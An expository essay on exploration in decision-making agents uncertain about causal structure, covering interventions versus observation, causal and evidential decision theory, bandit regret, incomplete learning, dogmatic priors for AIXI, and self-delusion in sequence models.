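# Exploration and learning guarantees for agents uncertain about the causal structure of their actions

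## Causal structure, counterfactuals and regret

An agent choosing between actions needs beliefs about what each would cause, and those beliefs can be missing or wrong even when data are plentiful. A hospital may have thousands of records in which patients on a certain drug recovered faster, but its staff may not know whether the drug worked or whether doctors gave it mostly to patients who were already recovering. The direct way to find out is to try the drug and observe what happens. Researchers call this exploration, which means choosing an action for what it may reveal as well as for its expected reward.

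Exploration can lead to losses, since an untested action may turn out worse than the familiar one, and in some settings the damage is permanent. Much of the theory concerns how large these losses have to be. Its results are learning guarantees, which are proofs that an agent following a given procedure will lose no more than a stated amount if its environment meets certain conditions. To read such a proof, one needs a notation for what causes what, from causal modelling; an account of how beliefs about causes should guide a choice, which philosophers have debated since about 1970; and a way of counting losses, from the study of bandit problems in machine learning.

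### Seeing an action and performing it

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and each node carries a probability distribution over its own values given the values of its parents. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any complete assignment of values:

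P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines this by removing the factor for X from the product above and substituting x wherever X appears as a parent of another variable. On the diagram, this removes the arrows into X and leaves the rest unchanged.

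The edit matters because people rarely act at random. Schulte and Poupart (2024) give the example of doctor visits in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. People who visit a doctor are often ill, so P(illness | visit) is high. Sending someone to the doctor does not make that person ill, so P(illness | do(visit)) equals P(illness), the rate in the population. Observing an action and performing it can even shift an estimate in opposite directions. Fusco (2023) points out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that learning you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, while buying one makes you poorer.

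For a single decision the smallest useful graph has a hidden state s, an action a and an outcome e. The state affects both the action and the outcome, and the action affects the outcome. Everitt and colleagues derive two probabilities from it:

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The two lines differ only in the weight on the hidden state, because seeing someone act gives evidence about the state that led to the action, while setting the action from outside does not.

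A made-up set of records shows how large the difference can be. In each round a person either waited, for a sure payment of 0.5, or acted, for a payment of 1 or nothing. Those who acted got the 1 in 70% of cases. Now suppose that conditions were favourable in a quarter of all rounds, that acting pays off with probability 0.9 in favourable conditions and 0.1 otherwise, and that the people in the records could see the conditions, which the records leave out. They acted in 90% of favourable rounds and in 10% of the others. Someone therefore acted in favourable conditions in 22.5% of all rounds and in unfavourable ones in 7.5%, so that conditions were favourable in three quarters of the rounds in which anyone acted. This gives

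P(payoff | act) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

P(payoff | do(act)) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

An agent that cannot see the conditions and copies the successful actors would earn 0.3 a round, whereas waiting would earn 0.5.

The same records also fit a simpler graph with no hidden conditions, in which acting yields a reward 70% of the time for anyone. Both graphs assign the same probability to every possible entry, so more records of this kind would never distinguish them. The agent can distinguish them fairly quickly by acting without regard to the hidden conditions and observing its rewards.

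### Dependency hypotheses

A counterfactual is a conditional about a hypothetical possibility, such as "If the agent acted, it would get paid." The name is slightly misleading because the "if" part may well turn out to be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains. An agent deciding what to do needs one such conditional for each option.

In *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis (1981) defined a dependency hypothesis as a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present actions. In his example, a cat's owner can brush it, stroke it or leave it alone, and the cat can purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. Each hypothesis assigns one response to each option, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses. Under some of them the owner's choice affects the purring, and under others the cat responds the same way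 whatever the owner does. The owner does not know which hypothesis is true and divides credence among them.

Earlier versions of the theory assumed that each option had one definite outcome that would follow from it. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Take an offer to pay 100 dollars for a bet that returns 1 dollar if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, neither "you would lose 99" nor "you would lose 100" is true, both get probability zero, and the bet comes out with an expected value of zero, which makes it look acceptable. Lewis avoided this by letting each hypothesis specify the chances of the outcomes under each option. The expected utility of an option A is then

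EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

A causal graph with its probabilities filled in determines the chance of every outcome under every do(a), which is what this formula requires. For the records above, the average reward from acting would be 0.7 under the simple graph and 0.3 under the graph with hidden conditions, while waiting would average 0.5 under both. Strictly, the second graph contains two dependency hypotheses for any one round, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. An agent whose choice carries no information about the conditions can average the two without changing the formula's sum.

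### Newcomb's problem

Lewis's formula weights each hypothesis by P(K), the agent's credence before it takes the option into account. One could instead use P(K | A), the credence given that the agent takes the option. The two agree in ordinary cases, and the standard case in which they differ is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

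The agent faces a transparent box holding a thousand dollars and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor has been right in 99% of past cases.

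| Payoff in dollars | One box foreseen | Two boxes foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist computes expected utility with P(outcome | action). Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and two-boxing 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. A causal decision theorist uses P(outcome | do(action)). The choice cannot affect the earlier prediction, so the million is there with the same probability p either way, and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more for any p.

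A much less accurate predictor is enough. With these payoffs, the evidential calculation favours taking one box whenever accuracy exceeds 50.05%, and Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are therefore fairly common. An employer can guess an applicant's trustworthiness with better than chance accuracy, and a predictor that can read a program's source code may do far better.

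The dispute between the two theories is unresolved. One-boxers end up rich, and their defenders take this to be the whole point of deciding well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the usual reply is that the problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent might do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand even though the act itself is still a mistake. Evidential reasoning also faces a difficult case, which Everitt and colleagues call the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Stroking a kitten is pleasant but is also evidence of having the parasite, so the evidential theorist avoids it, even though stroking a kitten doesn't cause infection.

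A learning agent also needs different data under the two theories. MacDermott and colleagues observe that it can estimate P(outcome | action) by watching similar agents make the same decision. To estimate P(outcome | do(action)), it needs something like a randomised trial whose assignments the predictor could not have foreseen.

### What an agent can be wrong about

The agent with the records does not know which graph is true. More evidence of the right kind cures this sort of ignorance.

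The agent may also not know whether outcomes depend on its action or on its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. MacDermott and colleagues add a node for the policy to the graph of Newcomb's problem, with one arrow to the action and another to the way the predictor makes its prediction. The agent can then choose using E[utility | do(action)], which cuts the action off from the policy and leads to two-boxing, or E[utility | do(policy)], which changes the action and the prediction together and leads to one-boxing. They use the second quantity to characterise functional decision theory, a more recent rival of the causal and evidential theories. This uncertainty makes learning harder in a policy-dependent environment, one that responds to how the agent chooses. The agent needs to know what would happen under a different policy, and trying different actions under one unchanging policy may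 not reveal this.

Finally, every hypothesis the agent holds may be false. Proofs about learning often assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent's model is accurate and set aside problems of poor modelling. That is reasonable in a study of planning, but an agent acting in the world cannot ensure that its model is accurate. Suppose that acting yields a reward of 0.7 in summer and 0.3 in winter. An agent that considers only a constant 0.7 or a constant 0.3 will shift its credence from one false hypothesis to the other, perhaps with great confidence each time, and reweighting them will never give it a hypothesis in which the reward depends on the season.

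### Counting what ignorance costs

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, each of which gives a random reward from a distribution the agent does not know. The agent sees only the reward of the action it took.

Regret measures how much the agent loses by not knowing the distributions. It is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned, summed over rounds. In a simple bandit the best policy plays the best single action every time, so if μ* is the mean reward of that action and μ(aₜ) the mean reward of the action taken in round t, the expected regret after T rounds is

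R(T) = E[Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))].

Regret is sublinear when the average loss per round, R(T)/T, tends to zero as T grows. An agent that loses 0.2 in every round has linear regret, while one whose total loss grows like the square root or the logarithm of T has sublinear regret. In the long run, the second agent does about as well per round as if it had known the best action from the start. Reaching that point may take very many rounds, and sublinearity alone does not limit the loss in the first thousand.

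Back to the agent with the records. It has credence 0.4 in the graph where acting pays 0.7 and credence 0.6 in the graph where acting pays 0.3. The expected value of acting is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46,

which is less than the 0.5 it gets for waiting. If it looks only at the next reward, it waits. Waiting pays the same under both graphs, so it learns nothing, its credence stays at 0.4 and it waits again: the belief that keeps it from acting never gets tested. Over 1,000 rounds this costs nothing if the second graph is true and 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 if the first is.

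Even a single trial would raise total expected reward considerably. The trial itself lowers expected reward by 0.04. It succeeds with probability 0.46, and by Bayes' rule a success raises the credence in the first graph from 0.4 to about 0.61 and the expected value of acting to about 0.54. Even if the agent then committed permanently to one choice, the chance of switching to acting after a success would add about 20 to expected reward over the remaining 999 rounds.

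More trials make the agent's decision more reliable. Suppose it acts n times and then continues only if its average reward was above 0.5. It decides wrongly if that average differs from the true mean by at least 0.2 in the wrong direction. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, as stated in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, bounds the chance of this by exp(−2n × 0.2²) = exp(−0.08n). At n = 38 the bound is 0.048, or about 5%. The bound is conservative because it uses only the range of the rewards; for payoffs of 0 or 1, the exact chance is under 1%.

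If the second graph is true, the 38 trials add 38 × 0.2 = 7.6 to the regret. With the 5% risk of settling on the wrong action for the other 962 rounds, the expected regret is at most 16.8. If the first graph is true, the trials add no regret because acting is the right choice, and the risk of settling on the wrong action adds at most 9.2. Weighted by the agent's credences, the plan's expected regret is below 14, compared with 80 for the agent that never acts.

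The figure of 38 trials applies to a thousand rounds. If the agent accepts a fixed risk of settling on the wrong verdict, its expected loss per round is also fixed, so its regret grows linearly if the rounds continue forever. To keep the bound on the probability of a wrong verdict at 1/T over T rounds, the agent needs about 12.5 × ln T trials, which is 173 for a million rounds. Standard bandit methods instead spread their exploration out and don't need to know the number of rounds in advance.

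In each round of **epsilon-exploration**, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. With ε = 0.05 and two actions, the agent with the records would act about 25 times in 1,000 rounds by chance alone. If ε stays fixed, the loss per round doesn't shrink toward zero. Sublinear regret therefore requires ε to fall over time, but slowly enough that the agent never stops trying any action.

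In the UCB algorithm, the agent computes an upper confidence bound on each action's mean reward and plays the action with the highest bound. A common bound is the action's average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the round and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. The added term is large for actions the agent has seldom tried, so the agent eventually tries them again.

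A Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current credences, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. With credence 0.4 in the first graph, it would at first act in about 40% of rounds. Waiting doesn't change the credence, so the agent soon acts and starts to learn.

UCB uses no list of hypotheses, which increases its regret in this example. If the second graph is true and the agent knows the reward for waiting, UCB acts again whenever 0.3 + √(2 ln t / n) exceeds 0.5, or roughly 50 × ln t times by round t. This means about 345 trials and a regret of about 69 in the first thousand rounds, and about 690 trials and a regret of about 138 in the first million. The regret grows logarithmically and is therefore sublinear, but the agent that knew the reward for acting was either 0.7 or 0.3 could manage with far fewer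 trials.

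## How wrong causal beliefs survive an agent's own experience

Bandit algorithms make an agent keep trying actions that look bad. An agent that instead picks whatever it expects to be best over the long run also has a reason to experiment, because what it learns may improve its later choices. But that reason is sometimes too weak to make it experiment, and the agent can then keep acting on a false belief about what its actions cause without ever seeing anything that contradicts it.

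### Beliefs that nothing disturbs

Decision theorists call such a resting point a steady state. The formal definition uses structural models. A structural model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable, which fixes its value given its parents and some background conditions, together called the context. The agent knows how likely each context u is, written π(u), but not which model is true, so it spreads its credence μ over several models M. An action sets one or more variables by intervention and lets the agent observe others. The value of an action a is

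Val(a, μ) = Σ μ(M) × π(u) × [Util(a, M, u) + δ × max Val(a′, μ′)],

summed over all models and contexts. Util is the immediate payoff. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, says how much a payoff tomorrow counts compared with the same payoff today. The beliefs μ′ are those the agent would hold after seeing what M and u produce under a, and the maximum runs over tomorrow's actions a′. An informative action therefore gets credit for the better choices it makes possible later.

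A belief μ and an action a form a steady state if they meet two conditions:

- a has the highest value given μ;
- whatever the true model produces in response to a, in any context that can occur, leaves μ unchanged.

The agent then faces the same problem tomorrow with the same beliefs, and repeats the action. Neither condition requires the beliefs to be true.

A hypothetical community performs a ritual every morning because its members are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises regardless. If a sunrise has a payoff of 10 and the ritual has a payoff of -1, the members expect 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. The false model and the true one both predict a sunrise after the ritual, so no morning with the ritual can provide evidence against the false one. A single skipped morning would refute it, but the members see no reason to skip. They lose 1 a day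 forever, so their regret grows linearly.

Suppose the members were instead uncertain, giving credence p to the sun rising without the ritual, and expected one dark day if the experiment failed. With δ = 0.99, skipping the ritual once is worth it whenever p exceeds about 8%. With δ = 0.999 the threshold falls to about 0.9%, because there are more future mornings on which to benefit from dropping the ritual. For a patient agent, the value of information about causal structure can therefore justify testing a hypothesis that it thinks very unlikely. But if the members feared that the sun would never return after a failed experiment, they would skip the ritual only if p exceeded 90%.

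An agent that is certain of a false model may not stay certain. Suppose a governor considers paying a bounty for dead cobras to reduce their number. In his model, a bounty makes people hunt snakes, and the population falls from 1 to 0. His model leaves out that people will also breed snakes to collect the money, which raises the population to 2. Each unit of snakes costs him 2, and paying the bounty costs 1. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces the bounty and gets −5.

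The governor's model gave an increase in snakes probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine what he should believe after seeing one. The formal definition covers such cases by giving the agent conditional beliefs even for events it considers impossible. When he sees more snakes, the governor adopts the true model, withdraws the bounty, and remains in a steady state with a correct belief. Like the community, he had put no value on exploration, but his false belief happened to lead him to an action that exposed the error, while the community's led it to the one action that could not. More generally, an agent that overrates an action tends to take it and discover the mistake, but an agent that underrates an action may never try it and so never learn that it was wrong.

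### When behaviour settles down

When the context never varies, each model predicts exactly one observation for each action. An agent with finitely many models then always reaches a steady state, provided that the true model is among those it could turn to and that it breaks ties consistently. An observation changes the agent's beliefs only by eliminating at least one model it had taken seriously, which can happen only finitely many times. After some round the beliefs therefore stop changing, and the agent repeats the action that is best under them. Here a steady-state action also has the highest immediate payoff under the agent's beliefs, because the agent has nothing left to learn from it that could make up for a lower payoff.

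Random contexts break the argument, because an observation may be unlikely under a model without ruling it out. Take an agent with two actions, left and right, and two hypotheses:

| Chance of a payoff of 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 50% | 75% |
| Second hypothesis | 75% | 50% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

Neither of the agent's hypotheses is true. If it leans towards the first, it plays right, which succeeds half the time, as the second hypothesis predicts. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A success and a failure together multiply them by 0.75, so ten of each would reduce even odds to about 0.06. Well before then, the agent switches to left, which also succeeds half the time, as the first hypothesis predicts. Whichever action the agent takes, the evidence over time favours the hypothesis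 under which the other action is better, so the agent keeps switching between them forever.

The agent always expects a reward of at least 0.625 a round but gets 0.5. Its regret is still zero because no action yields more. The ritual, by contrast, was perfectly stable but lost reward every day. The stability of an agent's behaviour therefore does not show whether it is losing reward.

Random outcomes can also keep an agent experimenting at a loss. Suppose an agent can give up some reward to run a test. Under each of two hypotheses, the test has a 50% chance of revealing which one is true, but in fact it never gives a result. A failed test is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the agent's credences don't change. If knowing the answer would be valuable enough, the agent keeps running the test. This too is a steady state, in which the agent gives up reward every round for information the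 test never provides.

### Suspecting that something is missing

The switching agent can't consider the truth, and it never suspects that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. A more cautious agent might suspect this without being able to say what is missing. One way to model it adds two quantities to the value function: ξ(a), the probability the agent gives to action a producing something that none of its models can explain, and v*, its guess at the total value of its future after such a discovery. Then

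Val*(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the usual value of a).

A further rule says how ξ changes with experience, and a steady state now also requires ξ to stay put.

In the ritual example with δ = 0.99, performing the ritual forever is worth 9/0.01 = 900. Skipping it once without any surprise is worth 0 today plus 0.99 × 900 = 891. If the members put v* at 1,000 and an uneventful skip would end their suspicion, they skip when their suspicion ξ exceeds 9/109, or about 8%. If they put v* at 900 or less, they never skip. If the ritual cost 8 instead of 1, performing it forever would be worth only 200, and with v* still at 1,000, a suspicion of 0.25% would be enough for them to skip. An agent of this kind looks for surprises mainly when its known options are poor, so a comfortable agent can stay wrong for as long as before.

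Nothing guarantees that ξ and v* are accurate either, since they are guesses about something the agent can't describe. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, studied a related learner that knows it may be unaware of some of its available actions and can play a special "explore" action to look for them. Whether it can learn to act nearly optimally depends on the chance of finding a new action with each further try. If that chance is too low, no algorithm can guarantee success. If it is somewhat higher, success is possible but may take exponential time, and if it is high enough, polynomial time suffices.

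A learner can search forever and still fail. Suppose that one useful action remains to be found and that the chance of finding it on try t is 1/(t + 1)². The probability that the search never succeeds is then exactly one half. If the chance were instead a constant 1% per try, the learner would be sure to find the action eventually. Halpern and colleagues show that their impossibility result holds even when the learner knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would bring, since knowing an action's value doesn't reveal what the action is.

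### Stopping too soon, optimally

The agents in the ritual and switching examples assigned zero probability to the truth. An agent that assigns it some probability and values information correctly might explore enough on its own.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and chooses among finitely many prices to maximise discounted profit. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise the result as showing that such a seller may never learn the truth about demand, even when pricing optimally. Economists call this incomplete learning.

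For example, a seller earns 0.5 per customer on average at a familiar price. At a new price, each sale earns 1 and either 75% or 25% of customers buy. The seller initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. Each sale at the new price multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 3, and each refusal divides them by 3. The optimal policy is to keep the new price until the odds fall below a cutoff, then return to the familiar one. The seller then learns nothing more about the new price, so if the true rate is 75%, the seller never finds out. The cutoff is about 0.235 for a discount factor of δ = 0.9, 0.029 for δ = 0.99 and 0.003 for δ = 0.999.

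| Discount factor | Seller gives up when refusals lead sales by | Chance of giving up if the new price is in fact better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 1 in 81 |
| 0.999 | 6 | 1 in 729 |

The last column follows from a standard fact about random walks. If 75% of customers buy, the chance that refusals ever outnumber purchases by m is (1/3)^m. More patience makes the error rarer, but its probability stays positive for any δ below 1. *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) describes the general result as well known: in bandits with independent arms and discounting, there is always some probability that the agent optimally settles on an inferior arm.

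The seller who gives up has made no mistake by the standard of discounted profit. After four more refusals than sales, the chance that the new price is better is about 1.2%, and checking again would cost more than it is worth. The same policy fails by the standard of regret, which weighs all rounds equally. If the new price is better, the policy has a 1/81 chance of losing 0.25 per customer forever, so its expected regret grows linearly. Whether an agent has explored enough therefore depends on which standard is used. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the analysis to more general problems. They showed that under broad conditions the agent's beliefs converge, though not always to the truth, and that complete learning is optimal only in some cases.

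An agent that considers only its next reward can stop learning even when it can choose from a continuum of prices. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. A seller who has credence 2/3 in the second line and maximises expected revenue from the next customer charges exactly 1. At that price the probability of a sale is 0.5 under both lines, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's credence, and the seller keeps charging 1. The best price is about 0.78 if the first line is right and 1.33 if the second is, so the seller loses 8% or 6% of the attainable revenue, respectively. A seller who starts with other beliefs may drift towards a price of 1 and stay there.

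Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this happens to an agent that never explores on purpose. Their greedy agent has a finite list of possible reward functions that includes the true one. In each round it picks the function that best fits its past rewards and takes the action that is best under that function. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the list contains a "decoy", a false reward function whose best action is actually suboptimal but which correctly predicts that action's average reward. In the pricing table above, the belief that the new price sells to only 25% of customers is a decoy because it makes the familiar price look best and correctly predicts that this price earns 0.5.

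If the list contains a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each action, it has a positive probability of picking the decoy's action in every later round, so its expected regret grows linearly. If the list contains no decoy, the agent's regret grows only logarithmically. The absence of a decoy is a demanding condition, and Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy agents fail on almost all instances of several standard problems, including those where rewards are linear in the features of an action. Greedy agents do better when circumstances vary a lot from round to round, because the variation gives them information they would otherwise have to explore to get. The guaranteed lower bound on the probability of getting stuck can be tiny, though, so linear expected regret may still mean a small loss over any realistic number of rounds.

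*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (February 2026) describes such learning failures as widely observed in practice and typical in theory when people learn from one another, because each person would rather take the option with the best record than experiment for the benefit of others.

### Priors that forbid the test

Discounting makes an agent stop exploring after bad luck. A badly chosen prior can keep it from exploring at all, even if the prior gives some credence to every possibility. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this effect of the prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with positive credence in every computable environment and maximises expected discounted reward. AIXI therefore meets the realizability assumption whenever the true environment is computable.

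The construction starts from any computable policy, even a bad one, and an ordinary prior over environments. It adds a hypothesis called hell, which predicts the same observations and rewards as the ordinary prior as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, hell gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior puts weight 1/2 on hell and ε/2 on the ordinary prior, where ε is small.

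While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict its experience equally well, so its credence in hell stays at 1/(1 + ε). With rewards normalised to lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth 0 if hell is real and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to bring more than ε. For ε = 0.05, it is about 95% confident in hell and will keep following any policy that it expects to bring more than a twentieth of the maximum reward.

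Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter speak of unlucky or adversarial choices. Still, the theorem shows that a Bayesian agent may never correct an initial bias, even if its hypotheses are broad. A Bayesian that only predicts does more or less correct its bias, because data keep arriving whatever it believes, and a poor prior adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that acts also determines which data it gets. AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but in general it doesn't learn what other actions would have brought.

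### What forced exploration costs

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore even when it sees no reason to. For the ritual, one random skip is enough. For the seller stuck at a price of 1, a small price change is enough. At 0.9, 59% of customers would buy under one hypothesis and 53% under the other, so the seller's credence starts to change again as sales are observed. Harrison and colleagues found two modifications of the short-sighted policy whose total expected loss stays below a constant however many customers arrive. This guarantee is stronger than logarithmic regret, and it is possible because the seller knows that one of two specific demand curves is correct.

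Randomising over hypotheses also helps against dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.05, a Thompson sampling agent would draw a hypothesis other than hell about once in 21 draws, and could then deviate and discover that nothing terrible happens. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling comes to do as well as the optimal policy in a very broad class of environments, and that its regret is sublinear if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes.

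Forced exploration doesn't supply missing hypotheses, since the agent that switches between left and right already tries both actions endlessly. Exploration also has drawbacks in practice. Slivkins and colleagues point out that it can be wasteful or risky for the user being served at that moment, while the benefits go mostly to later users. It also complicates system design, and where users make the choices themselves, as with products on an online platform, nobody can force them to experiment.

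An agent that maximises expected discounted reward already accounts for the value of information, so forcing it to explore lowers its expected reward under its own prior. Requiring exploration anyway means distrusting that prior. This distrust is justified for the community and its ritual. But if hell is real, the agent loses all later reward the first time it is forced to deviate, and its history up to that point is identical to the one it would have in a harmless world. Leike's regret guarantee excludes this case by assuming that mistakes are recoverable, but the agent can't check that assumption without risking the loss.

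## When an action counts as an experiment

When an agent forces itself to try an action, the resulting data show what the action causes only if no hidden factor influenced both the choice and the outcome. Choosing by coin flip ensures this, because whatever determines how the coin lands affects the reward only through the action. But randomising isn't always necessary, since UCB never does it and its averages still estimate causal effects.

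### Knowing the causes of one's own choices

Schulte and Poupart give a general condition. If the observed variables x include every parent of the action A, then

P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a).

Intervening on A removes one factor, P(a | parents of A), from the product that defines the joint distribution. When x fixes the parents, that factor is a constant and cancels when the probabilities are normalised, so seeing the action adds no information about the hidden state beyond what x provides.

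An online learner, which learns from its own actions as it goes, normally meets this condition. Its policy can respond only to what it has observed, so the causes of its actions are all in its own history, apart from any random numbers it uses, which affect only its choice of action. The learner can meet the condition without knowing the causal graph, and with any number of hidden variables in the environment.

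The agent does have to keep track of the information it based its actions on. Suppose the agent with the records could now see the conditions, and acted in 90% of favourable rounds and 10% of the others. If it averaged its rewards over all the rounds in which it acted, it would get 0.7 again, although acting in a randomly chosen round pays 0.3. Averaging separately for each condition would give the correct 0.9 and 0.1. If it never acted in unfavourable conditions, it would have no data on what acting does there.

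Logs of someone else's behaviour are a more serious problem, since they may leave out what the actor saw, as the original records did. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a player who shoots near the goal only when healthy, and a coach who can't see the player's health. In the coach's logs, half of all close-range shots score. But if the coach orders a player near the goal to shoot, the chance of scoring is only a quarter, because half the players who receive that order are injured and can't score. Players who learn from their own shots don't make this mistake, since they know whether they were healthy.

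Some logs are safe to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first trained on records of expert games, and Schulte and Poupart point out that anyone reading such a record can see the full state of the board.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. If it is trained on recordings of an expert's actions and their results, it can learn to predict what the expert will do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why such a model can fail as an agent when it samples actions from its own predictions and carries them out.

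In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. If the expert opens box 1, the model should infer that the prize is there. But if the model itself picks box 1, it has picked at random, so its choice is no evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call it self-delusion when a model draws the same conclusion in both cases.

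Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the action and o for what the agent finds. The wrong update and the corrected one are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The wrong update includes an extra factor, P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken the action. This factor belongs in the update only if the expert, rather than the model, took the action.

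| The agent picks box 1 | Choice treated as evidence | Choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the prize is in box 1, before choosing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same credence after choosing, before looking | 1 | 1/2 |
| Predicted chance of finding the prize | 1 | 1/2 |
| Credence in box 1 after finding the frog | Undefined, since the frog had probability 0 | 0 |

Self-delusion can occur even when the expert is fallible. Ortega and colleagues also consider a bandit with five arms, of which the best pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent pulls an arm and gets nothing. The failure should divide the odds that this arm is best, relative to any other arm, by three. But if the agent also treats its own pull as the expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, so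 they double overall despite the failure.

In one simulated run of 20 rounds, an agent making this error pulled the same inferior arm 19 times and won five times. In another it mostly pulled a different inferior arm, and in a third it found the best one. In all three runs with the corrected update, the agent was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Six short runs only illustrate the error, but the odds show that it is systematic. Once the agent is nearly sure of a wrong arm, its own pulls raise its confidence faster, on average, than the poor rewards lower it.

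### From interventions to Thompson sampling

The corrected update also gives a rule for acting. The agent's next action has the distribution

P(a | history) = Σ P(a | θ, history) × P(θ | do(past actions), past observations), summed over θ.

Ortega and Daniel Braun had introduced this rule in 2010 as the Bayesian control rule. The agent can follow it without computing the sum by using Thompson sampling, which means drawing one θ according to its current beliefs and doing what the expert would do if that θ were true. If each θ is a causal hypothesis, such as one of the two graphs that fit the records, the expert can be the policy that is best under that hypothesis.

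Whether the agent with the records learns at all depends on how it updates on its own action. It starts with credence 0.4 in the graph where acting yields 0.7. If it draws that graph, it acts, and acting should not make it any surer of the graph. If it instead updated as if an informed expert had chosen the action, it would become certain of the graph, and no number of failures would change its mind. If it drew the other graph, it would become equally certain of that one and wait forever. The first draw is wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and a wrong draw adds 0.2 to regret each round, so the expected regret of an agent that updates this way grows by 0.096 per round indefinitely.

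Applying the correction requires knowing the order of causes. Suppose someone puts the prize in box 1 or box 2 after seeing which one the agent picked. The choice then affects the location, and Ortega and colleagues show that P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ | a). An agent that doesn't know whether the prize was placed before or after its choice therefore doesn't know which update is right.

A language model faces the same difficulty, since the text it continues often includes its own earlier output. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, is told that it's tacos, agrees, and then says cheeseburgers when asked again. It treats its own earlier guesses as information about the menu. The effect should be small where the user's messages or other observations are informative enough to outweigh it, but it can be large where they are ambiguous and the model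 has no way to find out more. Retraining a model on its own output would make the effect worse, because the new data would confirm its existing biases.

Training can in principle remove the delusion. During training, the agent predicts the expert's action, samples its own action and continues. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training penalty depends on how much probability the agent gave to the expert's action. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching. The method requires an expert who knows θ and remains available throughout training.

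A fixed set of demonstrations can't replace this expert. When the agent's sampled action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't contain what would have followed. Another recording might start with the sampled action, but it may come from a task with a different θ. Even recordings of every possible sequence of actions and observations don't solve this problem. The agent also needs an assumption about what the expert knew, which the recordings can't supply.

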